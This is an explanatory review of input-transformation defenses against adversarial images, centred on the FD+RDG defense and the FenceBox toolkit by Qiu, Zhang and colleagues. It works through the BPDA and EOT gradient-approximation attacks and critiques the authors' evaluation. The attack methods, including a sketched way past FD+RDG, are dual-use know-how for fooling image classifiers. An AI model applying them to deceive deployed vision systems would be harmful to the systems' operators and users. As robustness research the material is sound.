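# Input-transformation defenses against adversarial examples by Han Qiu, Tianwei Zhang and colleagues

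## What are adversarial examples, and how can changing the input hide a model's gradients?

An input-transformation defense protects an image classifier by altering each image, for instance by compressing or warping it, before the classifier processes it. Han Qiu, Yi Zeng, Tianwei Zhang and co-authors proposed several such defenses, first in a preprint of May 2020. In December 2020, Han Qiu, Zeng, Zhang, Yong Jiang and Meikang Qiu released *FENCEBOX*, which describes an open-source toolkit. A revised version of the preprint, *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, by Han Qiu, Zeng, Qinkai Zheng, Shangwei Guo, Zhang and Hewu Li, appeared in a journal online in April 2021 and in print in March 2024.

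An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, usually invisibly to people, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a nearly identical copy that the network got wrong. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

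Write f for the classifier and x for the image. The attacker wants the smallest change δ that alters the output:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, commonly measured as either the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance) or the Euclidean distance over the whole image (the ℓ2 distance). Many attacks instead set a limit ε on this size and search for any change within it that causes an error. Qiu and co-authors allow an ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

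Random guessing rarely finds such a δ, so attackers use the gradient, the direction and rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training a network's weights, can supply them for the pixels too. The fast gradient sign method then takes one step:

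x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within ε of the original if it has moved too far. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD.

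### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense in full, except for any random numbers that the defense draws at test time. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the system, but can build adversarial examples on a different model that may also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of adversarial examples carry over in this way. Some early defense papers used a "gray-box" setting, where the attacker knows the model but is unaware of the defense. Qiu and co-authors reject that setting in both *FENCEBOX* and the journal paper, on the old security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. They claim protection in the white-box setting, the hardest for a defender.

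Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label l′ chosen in advance, so that f(x + δ) = l′. Qiu and co-authors test targeted attacks and expect their defenses to mitigate untargeted ones similarly, but the targeted results don't guarantee this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that targeted attacks are harder to carry out and that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to show. Even when few targeted attacks succeed, many images may therefore still get some other wrong label.

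The main rival to transforming the input is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples against a model as it learns and train it to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest over the model's weights θ:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the attack and the outer minimization trains the model to resist it. Qiu and co-authors accept that this method works against a range of attacks, but they object to how much computation it needs for large models and datasets. They want a defense that an operator can place in front of a trained model without retraining it.

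### How a transformation hides the gradient

If f is the model and g is the transformation, the protected system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f at g(x) times the derivative of g at x. If the derivative of g is zero or undefined, the product is useless to an attacker, however informative the gradient of f is.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, set out to exploit this. They tested five transformations:

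- cropping and rescaling
- bit-depth reduction, which leaves each pixel only a few possible values
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimization, which drops pixels at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest
- image quilting, which replaces small patches of the image with similar patches from a database of clean pictures

They wrote that g should ideally be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic", because an attacker would then struggle even with full knowledge of it. Their experiments covered only gray-box and black-box attacks, so they did not test this claim in a white-box setting. Their best defenses stopped 60% of the gray-box attacks and 90% of the black-box attacks.

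Athalye and colleagues call the gradients that such designs produce "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defense contains a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers drawn at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw can be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs many rounds of neural-network computation before classifying, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large as it passes back through those rounds.

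In each case adversarial examples can still exist, and the defense has only blocked the usual way of finding them. An attacker can get around vanishing and exploding gradients by writing x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g leaves its outputs unchanged, and searching over z instead. Rounding, compression and random distortion mostly produce shattered and stochastic gradients, which attackers handle with two other techniques.

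### BPDA and EOT

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the answer to shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defense forwards but computes the gradient through a differentiable stand-in. In the simplest case the stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Most preprocessors try to keep the picture recognizable, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is then roughly the derivative of x with respect to itself, which is 1. At an image x̂ this gives:

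∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In words: transform the image, take the classifier's ordinary gradient at the transformed image, and apply that gradient to the original.

Suppose an image has a single pixel x, and the defense g rounds it to the nearest 0.2. The classifier computes the score 4z − 2 from the rounded value z and answers "cat" if the score is negative and "dog" if it is positive. At x = 0.42, z is 0.4, the score is −0.4, and the answer is "cat". An attacker who wants "dog" computes the gradient of the whole system, but it is exactly zero because every x between 0.3 and 0.5 rounds to 0.4, so the attack stalls. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and uses the slope of 4z − 2, which is 4. The slope is positive, so the attacker increases x. A step of 0.05 gives x = 0.47, which still rounds to 0.4 and leaves the score unchanged. The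 slope is still 4, so the attacker takes another step to x = 0.52, which rounds to 0.6. The score becomes 0.4 and the answer changes to "dog", after a total change of 0.1 in x.

The general form drops the requirement that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker may pick any differentiable function s that approximates g, or that approximates some awkward layer inside the network, and compute:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ (derivative of s at x) × (gradient of f at g(x))

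Athalye and colleagues used this form on thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. For the backward pass, they replaced the abrupt jumps from 0 to 1 with continuous ramps. When the team that proposed the defense tested the encoding without adversarial training, their own attack lowered the model's accuracy only to 50% at a budget of 0.031. BPDA lowered it to 0%. The replacement has to be limited to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against this defense and failed completely against another. BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because the direction of each step is slightly inaccurate.

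The difference between the two forms matters for what Qiu and co-authors built, because a transformation that moves pixels far from their original places makes g(x) ≈ x a less accurate assumption and so weakens the identity version of BPDA. An attacker could still use a better approximation of g. In the journal paper, Qiu and co-authors note that other researchers had trained neural networks to imitate non-differentiable defenses, and that these attacks beat more defenses than the identity function does.

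For stochastic gradients the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It began as a way to make adversarial objects that survive changes of viewpoint and lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied angles. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attacker aims at the average output over all draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

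∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)), for k random draws t₁, …, tₖ

An image that fools the classifier under most random draws of the defense's transformation will probably fool it under the next draw, so the attacker doesn't need to predict that draw.

A defense can be both random and non-differentiable. An attacker can then combine BPDA and EOT by sampling several transformations, computing a BPDA gradient for each, and averaging the gradients. Qiu and co-authors most want to withstand this combined attack, called BPDA+EOT.

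### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The defenses' creators had claimed white-box robustness without proving it mathematically. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and partially broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

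Two of the broken defenses are direct predecessors of the work by Qiu and co-authors. One is the set of five transformations from Guo and colleagues. EOT alone defeated cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity stand-in defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Combining EOT and BPDA defeated total variance minimization and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. Against the strongest of the five, every targeted attack succeeded and accuracy dropped to 0%, at a root-mean-square change of 0.05 according to the paper's text (its summary table lists 0.005).

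The other predecessor is the defense in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017). It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns per image. Combined with an adversarially trained model, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all the patterns at once as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack, on a small fixed set of patterns, left one standard network with 32.8% accuracy. EOT needs only a fresh sample of patterns at each step, and it reduced that accuracy to 0.0% within a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues got this result even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

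The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Under outside attack, the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, at the 0.031 budget. This confirmed the 46% they had reported themselves. However, adversarial training was hard to scale to ImageNet, and training against ℓ∞ changes gives little protection against other kinds of changes. Results have since improved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that model first on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

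From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew up a list of warning signs that a defense is hiding gradients, though they caution that the list may not catch every case:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. Iterative attacks are strictly stronger, so they have probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change fall short of 100% success. An attacker who may change everything should always win.
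- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Some testing tools now automate parts of this. *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, screens models for a suspicious gap between white-box and black-box results before the main evaluation.

The second sign helped correct one of the study's own results. The 2018 study reported 0% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that Carlini's re-implementation had weakened the defense by not averaging outputs over several passes. The original attack mostly failed against the correct version, with a targeted success rate below 50% even after more than 10,000 steps. Yet adversarial examples made on the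 undefended network, with no knowledge of the pruning, succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning on the forward pass but took gradients from the undefended network on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.1%.

They also warn against treating BPDA as a "magic black-box". Its gradients are wrong by construction, and a careless BPDA attack often does worse than an attack without it. When BPDA fails against a defense, the defense may be robust, or the attacker may just have chosen a poor stand-in.

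## How do the two-step defense and FenceBox work?

Qiu and co-authors set three requirements for the defense. It must not retrain the model or change its structure. It must be a preprocessing function general enough to suit many models and many kinds of attack. It must also require little computation and reduce accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. They object to defenses that alter or retrain the model partly because of the computation they require. In the journal paper, they also object that such defenses are not general enough to cover various types of attack.

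The preprint, *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), by Han Qiu, Zeng, Zheng, Zhang, Meikang Qiu and Gerard Memmi, lists four properties that a good transformation g should have:

- **f(g(x)) = f(x) for clean images.** This property stops no attack. It keeps the system usable.
- **g(x) is far from x.** The target is BPDA, which in its simplest form treats g as the identity function.
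- **g is random.** Randomness hinders standard attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and makes g harder to approximate.
- **g is non-differentiable.** Standard attacks then have no gradient to follow, and EOT has none to average.

It is hard to get all four properties from one simple operation, so Qiu and co-authors chain two together. A random distortion provides the distance and randomness, and a compression step makes the defense non-differentiable.

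### The distortion step

Random Distortion over Grids (RDG) stretches some parts of an image and squeezes others. It has two parameters, the cell size d and the distortion limit δ, and the journal paper describes four stages:

1. Pick one of the four corners at random as the starting point.
2. Lay a grid over the image from that corner, cell by cell. For each cell, draw δx and δy from U(−δ, δ), the uniform distribution between −δ and δ. The cell is then d(1 + δx) pixels wide and d(1 + δy) pixels high.
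3. Copy the contents of each irregular cell into a regular d × d cell of a new image. A cell wider than d has to lose columns to fit, and a narrower one has to stretch. Whatever ends up outside the frame is lost.
4. Crop or pad the result to the original size.

With cells of 20 pixels and δ = 0.15, widths vary between 17 and 23. If the first draw is 0.15, RDG squeezes 23 columns into 20 and drops three. If the second draw is −0.10, it stretches 18 columns over 20. The first 40 columns of the new image then come from the first 41 of the original, so everything that follows is one pixel out of place. These offsets add up, and at the far side of an image 299 pixels wide, the typical offset would be six or seven pixels. A person would hardly care about a shift that small, but it moves nearly every pixel. Qiu and colleagues report that at δ = 0.15 the step drops 20–30% of the pixels in an ImageNet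 picture and changes the coordinates of more than 90%.

### The compression step

Feature Distillation (FD), which comes from another group (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), is based on JPEG. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients, which range from the block's average brightness to its finest checkerboard pattern. It then divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result to an integer, which is multiplied by the same step when someone opens the file. The rounding loses information and gives the compression function a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

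Standard JPEG uses large steps for high frequencies because people barely notice those frequencies. Liu and colleagues chose the steps differently because a neural network may depend on high frequencies, and an adversarial change can be at any frequency. They measured how much each coefficient varies across clean images and treated the 15 that vary most as the ones that matter for accuracy. Those get a step of 20, and the other 49 get a step of 30. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent study of several defenses, notes that such settings have to be found by experiment.

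There is some theory behind the size of the steps. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, no coefficient in a block changes by more than 8ε. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a step, so the erasure is certain when

quantization step > 16ε

with ε in brightness levels from 0 to 255. The steps of 20 and 30 therefore guarantee protection against changes of up to about 1.2 and 1.9 levels. The limit that Qiu and co-authors allow the attacker is 8 levels, which would need a step above 128. The formula covers the worst case, and FD can remove a good deal more than that from a typical adversarial image, but at this budget it offers no guarantee.

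The guarantee also requires the image to have been compressed before the attack. Suppose a coefficient is 44.9 and the step is 30. It would round to 30, but an attacker who raises it to 45.1 makes it round to 60, so compression turns a change of 0.2 into a change of 30. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a "two pass" version, in which the camera compresses the image before an attacker can alter it. The coefficient is then already 30, and if an attacker raises it to 30.2, it rounds back to 30. A preprocessor that first receives the image after the attack, as in the setting of Qiu and co-authors, can only use the "one pass" version, which has the rounding problem.

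Liu and colleagues measured FD at 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 32 seconds for image quilting and 39 for total variance minimization, the two strongest transformations of Guo and colleagues. FD reduced accuracy on clean images by one percentage point.

### The combined defense and its variant

The main defense, FD+RDG, compresses the image with FD and then distorts it with RDG. A variant, FD+Rand, replaces the distortion with the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. In the preprint, this variant pads the image to 400 × 400 pixels instead of 331 × 331, then shrinks it back to the classifier's usual 299 × 299.

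To show that g(x) is far from x, the preprint compares original images with their transformed versions. The ℓ2 distance, the root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, is 0.194 for FD+RDG, nearly four times the attacker's limit of 0.05. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, and is 1 when they are identical. FD+RDG scores 0.309, yet its accuracy on clean images is still 0.95. For FD+Rand, the preprint gives a clean accuracy of 0.94 in one table and 0.92 in another.

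An image can change a lot by both measures and still keep its label because the measures compare each position in one image with the same position in the other. If a picture of a zebra is shifted three pixels to the left, many black pixels land where white ones were, so both measures show a large change even though the zebra is intact. Classifiers handle small shifts well, so the first two properties can hold together. A poor SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that g has destroyed information an attacker needs.

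### Do the properties block the attacks?

The preprint treats g(x) ≈ x as the key assumption of BPDA, which would mean that a large distance between g(x) and x disables the attack. But Athalye and colleagues treat the assumption as only a special case, and the identity function as the easiest substitute for g to try.

A row of five pixels shows what distance does and doesn't achieve. Let the values be

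0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3

and let g shift them one place to the right, filling the gap with zero:

0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8

Suppose the classifier's score is the value in third place, now 0.5, and the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient at the shifted row is 1 in third place and 0 elsewhere. With the identity stand-in, the attacker applies this gradient unchanged to the original row and so raises the wrong pixel, the third, from 0.2 to 0.3. The shift then moves that pixel to fourth place, where the classifier ignores it, so the score stays at 0.5.

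But the attacker knows that g shifts the row by one, so they can move the gradient back one place, to the second pixel. Raising that pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score to 0.6. The shift therefore stops an attack that treats g as the identity when computing the gradient, but not one that reverses the shift.

RDG is a more complicated shift, and the same reasoning applies. Once the random numbers are fixed, each pixel of the output is a copy of one input pixel or a fixed blend of a few neighbors. The output is then linear in the pixel values and can be written as A·x, where the matrix A depends only on the draw. The chain rule gives

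∇ₓ f(A·x) = Aᵀ · (gradient of f at A·x)

where the transpose Aᵀ carries each part of the gradient back to the pixel it came from. This is an inference from the definition of RDG, and the preprint does not put it this way. *FENCEBOX* does lend it support: there, Qiu and colleagues attack RDG on its own with EOT, which works only if a gradient can pass through RDG.

Randomness doesn't rescue the argument, because an attacker who uses EOT simulates the draws and so knows A for each of them.

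The remaining obstacle is that FD is non-differentiable. With FD inside g, every gradient that EOT would average is zero or undefined. The preprint is right about this, and FD blocks EOT alone, but it doesn't block EOT combined with BPDA. BPDA can use the identity as a reasonable approximation of FD, since compression leaves every pixel in place and changes its value only moderately.

The two halves of FD+RDG can therefore each get the treatment that suits them. The attacker runs both steps forwards, and on the way back uses the exact derivative for the distortion and the identity for the compression:

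estimated gradient = (1/k) · Σ Aᵢᵀ · (gradient of f at Aᵢ·FD(x)), for k random draws

The four properties don't rule this out, but they make it harder for an attack that uses the identity for the whole of g to succeed, because such an attack spreads its changes over the wrong pixels. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice. In the journal paper, Qiu and colleagues suggest an attack along these lines that approximates only part of the preprocessing function, and they leave it to future work.

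### The journal revision

The revised paper cuts the list to three properties. It keeps usability and non-differentiability, but replaces the requirements that g be random and that g(x) be far from x with "non-approximation", meaning that it should be difficult to find any differentiable function whose gradient is close to that of g. This is a better target because it no longer assumes that the attacker will replace g with the identity function. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge other possible substitutes for g, including trained neural networks, and test one.

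They still rely on randomness to make g hard to approximate. They argue that if g is random enough, an attacker will struggle to find a deterministic function to replace it. That is probably true of a single function, but an attacker who uses EOT can use a different replacement for each random draw of g.

The evidence they offer for the property has the same weakness. They transformed each of 1,000 ImageNet images 100 times, picked two of the outputs at random, and measured how much those differed. (The preprint compared the output with the original, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.)

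| Defense | ℓ2 between two outputs | SSIM between two outputs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised two-step defense | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| SHIELD (random JPEG quality per block) | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Total variance minimization | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| FD | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Qiu and colleagues take the top row as a sign that their function is the hardest to approximate. But random resizing and padding scores almost the same and needs no approximation, because it is differentiable for a given draw. EOT alone broke it in 2018. The score measures how much the output varies, not how hard it is to get a gradient.

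The compression step changed more than the distortion. In place of Liu and colleagues' two step sizes, the journal version learns a table from attacks. The procedure takes a set of clean images and adversarial versions of them, made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for the smallest change that works. It converts every 8 × 8 block of both versions to frequencies, finds the one coefficient that the attack altered most, and adds 1 to that coefficient's count. With the counts for all blocks in a table Q₀, the quantization steps are

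Q = 80 · Q₀ / max(Q₀) + 20

so they run from 20, for frequencies that the attack seldom changes most, to 100 for the one it changes most often. The largest changes turned out to fall mainly on a block's average brightness and on low frequencies. In photographs those also tend to vary most, and so Liu and colleagues' method would usually give them the smaller step. The two tables pull in opposite directions here: one spares the frequencies that the classifier relies on, and the other rounds hardest where the attacker has been. By Liu and colleagues' formula, even a step of 100 guarantees the removal of changes only up to 6.25 levels, still short of 8.

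Qiu and colleagues tried distortion limits (δ) from 0.01 to 0.30. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.95 or 0.96 up to δ = 0.20, then fell to 0.91 at 0.30. They chose 0.15.

### What FenceBox contains

*FENCEBOX* includes RDG and FD in a toolkit of 15 transformations, grouped into three families of five. A few come from earlier defense papers. For many of the others, Qiu and colleagues added randomness to methods from data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. The table describes three transformations from each family. Accuracy is measured on clean images that the classifier labels correctly without any defense, so 0.95 means that the transformation alone makes it mislabel 5 in 100.

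| Family | Transformation | What it does | Settings | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Stochastic affine transformation | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image | Shift up to 16% of the side, rotation up to 4°, scale 0.84–1.16 | 0.98 |
| Distortion | Random sized padding | Enlarges the image, pads it with gray, shrinks it back | Enlargement up to 1.3 times | 0.96 |
| Distortion | Stochastic elastic transform | Warps the whole image smoothly, with no grid | Warp strength 60, smoothing width 10 | 0.95 |
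| Compression | Bit-depth reduction | Leaves each color channel fewer possible values | 3 bits, or 8 values | 0.92 |
| Compression | SHIELD | Gives each 8 × 8 block its own random JPEG quality | As in the original SHIELD paper | 0.93 |
| Compression | Random JPEG | Draws one JPEG quality for the whole image | Quality 20–80 | 0.93 |
| Noise | Stochastic motion blur | Smears the image along a random line | Blur 3–9 pixels wide | 0.92 |
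| Noise | Stochastic glass blur | Swaps nearby pixels, as if behind frosted glass | Swaps over 1–4 pixels, 1–3 rounds | 0.83 |
| Noise | Random coarse dropout | Blanks out small boxes | Up to 8 boxes, each up to 8 pixels a side | 0.94 |

The remaining six are RDG, random cropping, FD, random WebP (similar to JPEG but newer), Gaussian noise, and pixel deflection, which replaces pixels with randomly chosen neighbors. RDG uses δ = 0.33 here, more than double the journal paper's limit, and also has a clean accuracy of 0.95. Qiu and colleagues describe the effect of all 15 on clean images as slight. That description fits most of them but hardly fits glass blur, which makes the model misclassify 17 in 100 clean images.

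The families are not equally promising when judged by the preprint's own properties. Compression involves rounding, which removes the gradient, but it changes the image so little that the identity function still approximates it well. Distortion moves pixels, so the identity approximates it poorly. Noise often neither removes the gradient nor makes the identity a poor approximation. If a defense adds random noise n to an image x, the derivative of x + n with respect to x is exactly 1, so the identity gives the correct gradient.

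A user can run one transformation or chain several. For attacks that combine BPDA and EOT, Qiu and colleagues recommend pairing a random distortion, to resist BPDA, with a non-differentiable compression, to resist EOT. They give FD+RDG as an example. The pair is fixed in advance, whereas the Barrage of Random Transforms, an earlier defense, picks a new set of operations for every image. Qiu and colleagues suggest that combining weak transformations can make a stronger defense. Athalye and colleagues were less hopeful, citing earlier work in which combined defenses were usually not much stronger than their strongest member.

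*FENCEBOX* also proposes stacking extra FD operations, as FD×2+RDG and FD×3+RDG, and credits the idea to Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues use "2x" and "3x" to mean one operation with steps two or three times as large. After one round of FD, every coefficient is already a multiple of its step, so a second round with the same steps and blocks should change almost nothing. If the stacked versions protect better, larger steps are the more likely reason, but the paper lists no settings for FD.

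Qiu and colleagues suggest two uses. A cloud company could offer "preprocessing-as-a-service" and clean its customers' images before its models process them. In edge computing, where a model runs on or near the device that collects the data, an administrator could place the toolkit between the camera and the model. Both uses meet the requirement that the model itself stay unchanged. Qiu and colleagues released the code on GitHub under Yi Zeng's account, and the journal paper links to a second GitHub repository for the revised defense. The published *FENCEBOX* experiments ran on TensorFlow 1.13.1. Google has since replaced that generation of TensorFlow, so repeating the experiments exactly requires an old installation.

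## How well did the defenses hold in the authors' own tests?

Qiu and co-authors used nearly the same setup in all three papers. They tested on Inception V3, a standard classifier that labels 78.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, using 100 pictures drawn at random from those it gets right. Each picture was assigned a random wrong label as the attacker's target. They report accuracy on the attacked images (ACC) and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of images that get the target label. An image that gets some other wrong label lowers ACC but does not count toward ASR, so the two figures need not add up to 100%.

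With 100 images, each percentage point is one image. A figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and an attack success rate of 0 could reflect a true rate of up to about 3%. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 images for their ImageNet tests.

### How much the attacker may change

In the tests with BPDA and EOT, the attacker may change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.05, measured as a root-mean-square change. That is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. This limit is more generous than the other one in these papers, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 and so keeps the root-mean-square change to at most 0.031.

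Qiu and co-authors say they took the 0.05 limit from Athalye and colleagues, who give two figures for their attack on the transformations of Guo and colleagues, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the summary table. The text also gives the limit as 0.01 in Guo and colleagues' unit, which divides the size of the change by the size of the image's pixel values. Pixel values in a typical photograph have a root mean square of roughly 0.5, so 0.01 in this unit is a change of about 0.005. The table is therefore probably right and the 0.05 a mistake. If so, Qiu and co-authors allowed their attackers changes ten times as large as the earlier attack needed, which makes their tests harder on the defense.

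### Single transformations

In *FENCEBOX*, Qiu and colleagues tested each of the 15 transformations alone against four standard attacks (an iterated fast gradient sign method, Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS and PGD) and then against BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. The first column of figures below gives the highest ASR among the four standard attacks, and the other two give BPDA's results at the 0.05 limit.

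| Transformation | Family | Highest ASR, standard attacks | ACC, BPDA | ASR, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random cropping | Distortion | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Stochastic affine transformation | Distortion | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Stochastic elastic transform | Distortion | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Random sized padding | Distortion | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| RDG | Distortion | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
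| FD | Compression | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Random JPEG | Compression | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Random WebP | Compression | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| SHIELD | Compression | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Compression | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Stochastic motion blur | Noise | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian noise | Noise | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Random coarse dropout | Noise | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
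| Stochastic glass blur | Noise | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Pixel deflection | Noise | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Thirteen of the 15 defenses look strong against the standard attacks, but Qiu and colleagues computed those attacks on the undefended model and applied the transformation only afterward. This assumes the attacker doesn't know about the defense, which is the gray-box setting they reject as unrealistic. The resulting figures can be misleading. Glass blur, for example, held the standard attacks to an attack success rate of 0.01, but BPDA reached 0.84.

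The standard attacks are also fragile because their changes can be very small. According to the preprint, the L-BFGS images differ from the originals by a root-mean-square change of only 0.001, about a third of a brightness level, because the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the undefended model. Almost any disturbance can undo a change that small. This made it hard to find a good distortion limit for FD+RDG. The ASR never rose above 0.01 for limits from 0.01 to 0.30, even though a limit of 0.01 changes the width of a 20-pixel cell by at most a fifth of a pixel. These tests therefore could not show which setting protects best.

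Under BPDA the distortions did far better than the other two families, as one would expect when the attacker uses the identity to approximate a function that moves pixels. RDG had the lowest ACC of the five distortions, well below plain random cropping. It failed against EOT, which cut its ACC to 0.09 and raised the ASR to 0.82. *FENCEBOX* has no EOT results for the other four distortions, but they also mostly move and blend pixels, so EOT would probably work on them.

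### FD+RDG against BPDA and EOT

The combined defense is meant to survive both techniques. In the preprint, Qiu and co-authors ran each attack until the changes reached the 0.05 limit, averaging over 30 random draws per step when they used EOT. (They tried between 2 and 40 draws and found little difference in ACC or ASR.)

| Defense | ACC, BPDA | ASR, BPDA | ACC, BPDA+EOT | ASR, BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
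| FD+RDG | 57% | 2% | 58% | 7% |
| FD+Rand | 63% | 3% | 54% | 9% |

The older random defenses did much worse. With either random resizing and padding or random cropping used alone, accuracy fell below 20% after 20 rounds of BPDA+EOT, and the attack success rate reached 100% after 50.

The 7% counts only the images that received the attacker's label. After the BPDA+EOT attack, the model labeled 58 of the 100 images correctly, gave 7 the attacker's label, and gave 35 some other wrong label. It misclassified 42 images in all, compared with about 5 without an attack. An attacker who only wanted errors would count all 42 as successes, and an attack designed for that goal could cause more. The result therefore gives little support to Qiu and co-authors' expectation that their defenses mitigate untargeted attacks in the same way.

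The ASR may still be worth considering because ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble each other. Athalye and colleagues point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, and some of the 35 errors may be of this kind. Others may come from the amount of change to the image rather than its direction. A test with random noise of the same strength would help separate the two, but none of the three papers reports one.

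The attack itself also looks weak. In *FENCEBOX*, Qiu and colleagues explain that their BPDA attack counts as a failure once the change to the image reaches the limit. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, would bring the image back within the limit and continue. Against FD+RDG, the BPDA attack reached the limit after 231 rounds. Its failures show only that one search went past the limit, and adversarial examples may still exist within it.

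Another sign is in the preprint's appendix. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and Qiu and co-authors seem to have computed it on the undefended model, as they did with the standard attacks in *FENCEBOX*. With a change of 0.03 per pixel, it left FD+RDG with an ACC of 53%. The BPDA+EOT attacker knows the defense, takes many steps and may change the image much more, yet left an ACC of 58%. The gap of five images is within the margin of error, but the informed attack should have lowered ACC much further than the single step did. BPDA+EOT did achieve a higher ASR, since the single step never produced the target label. A simple attack matching a stronger one is usually a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

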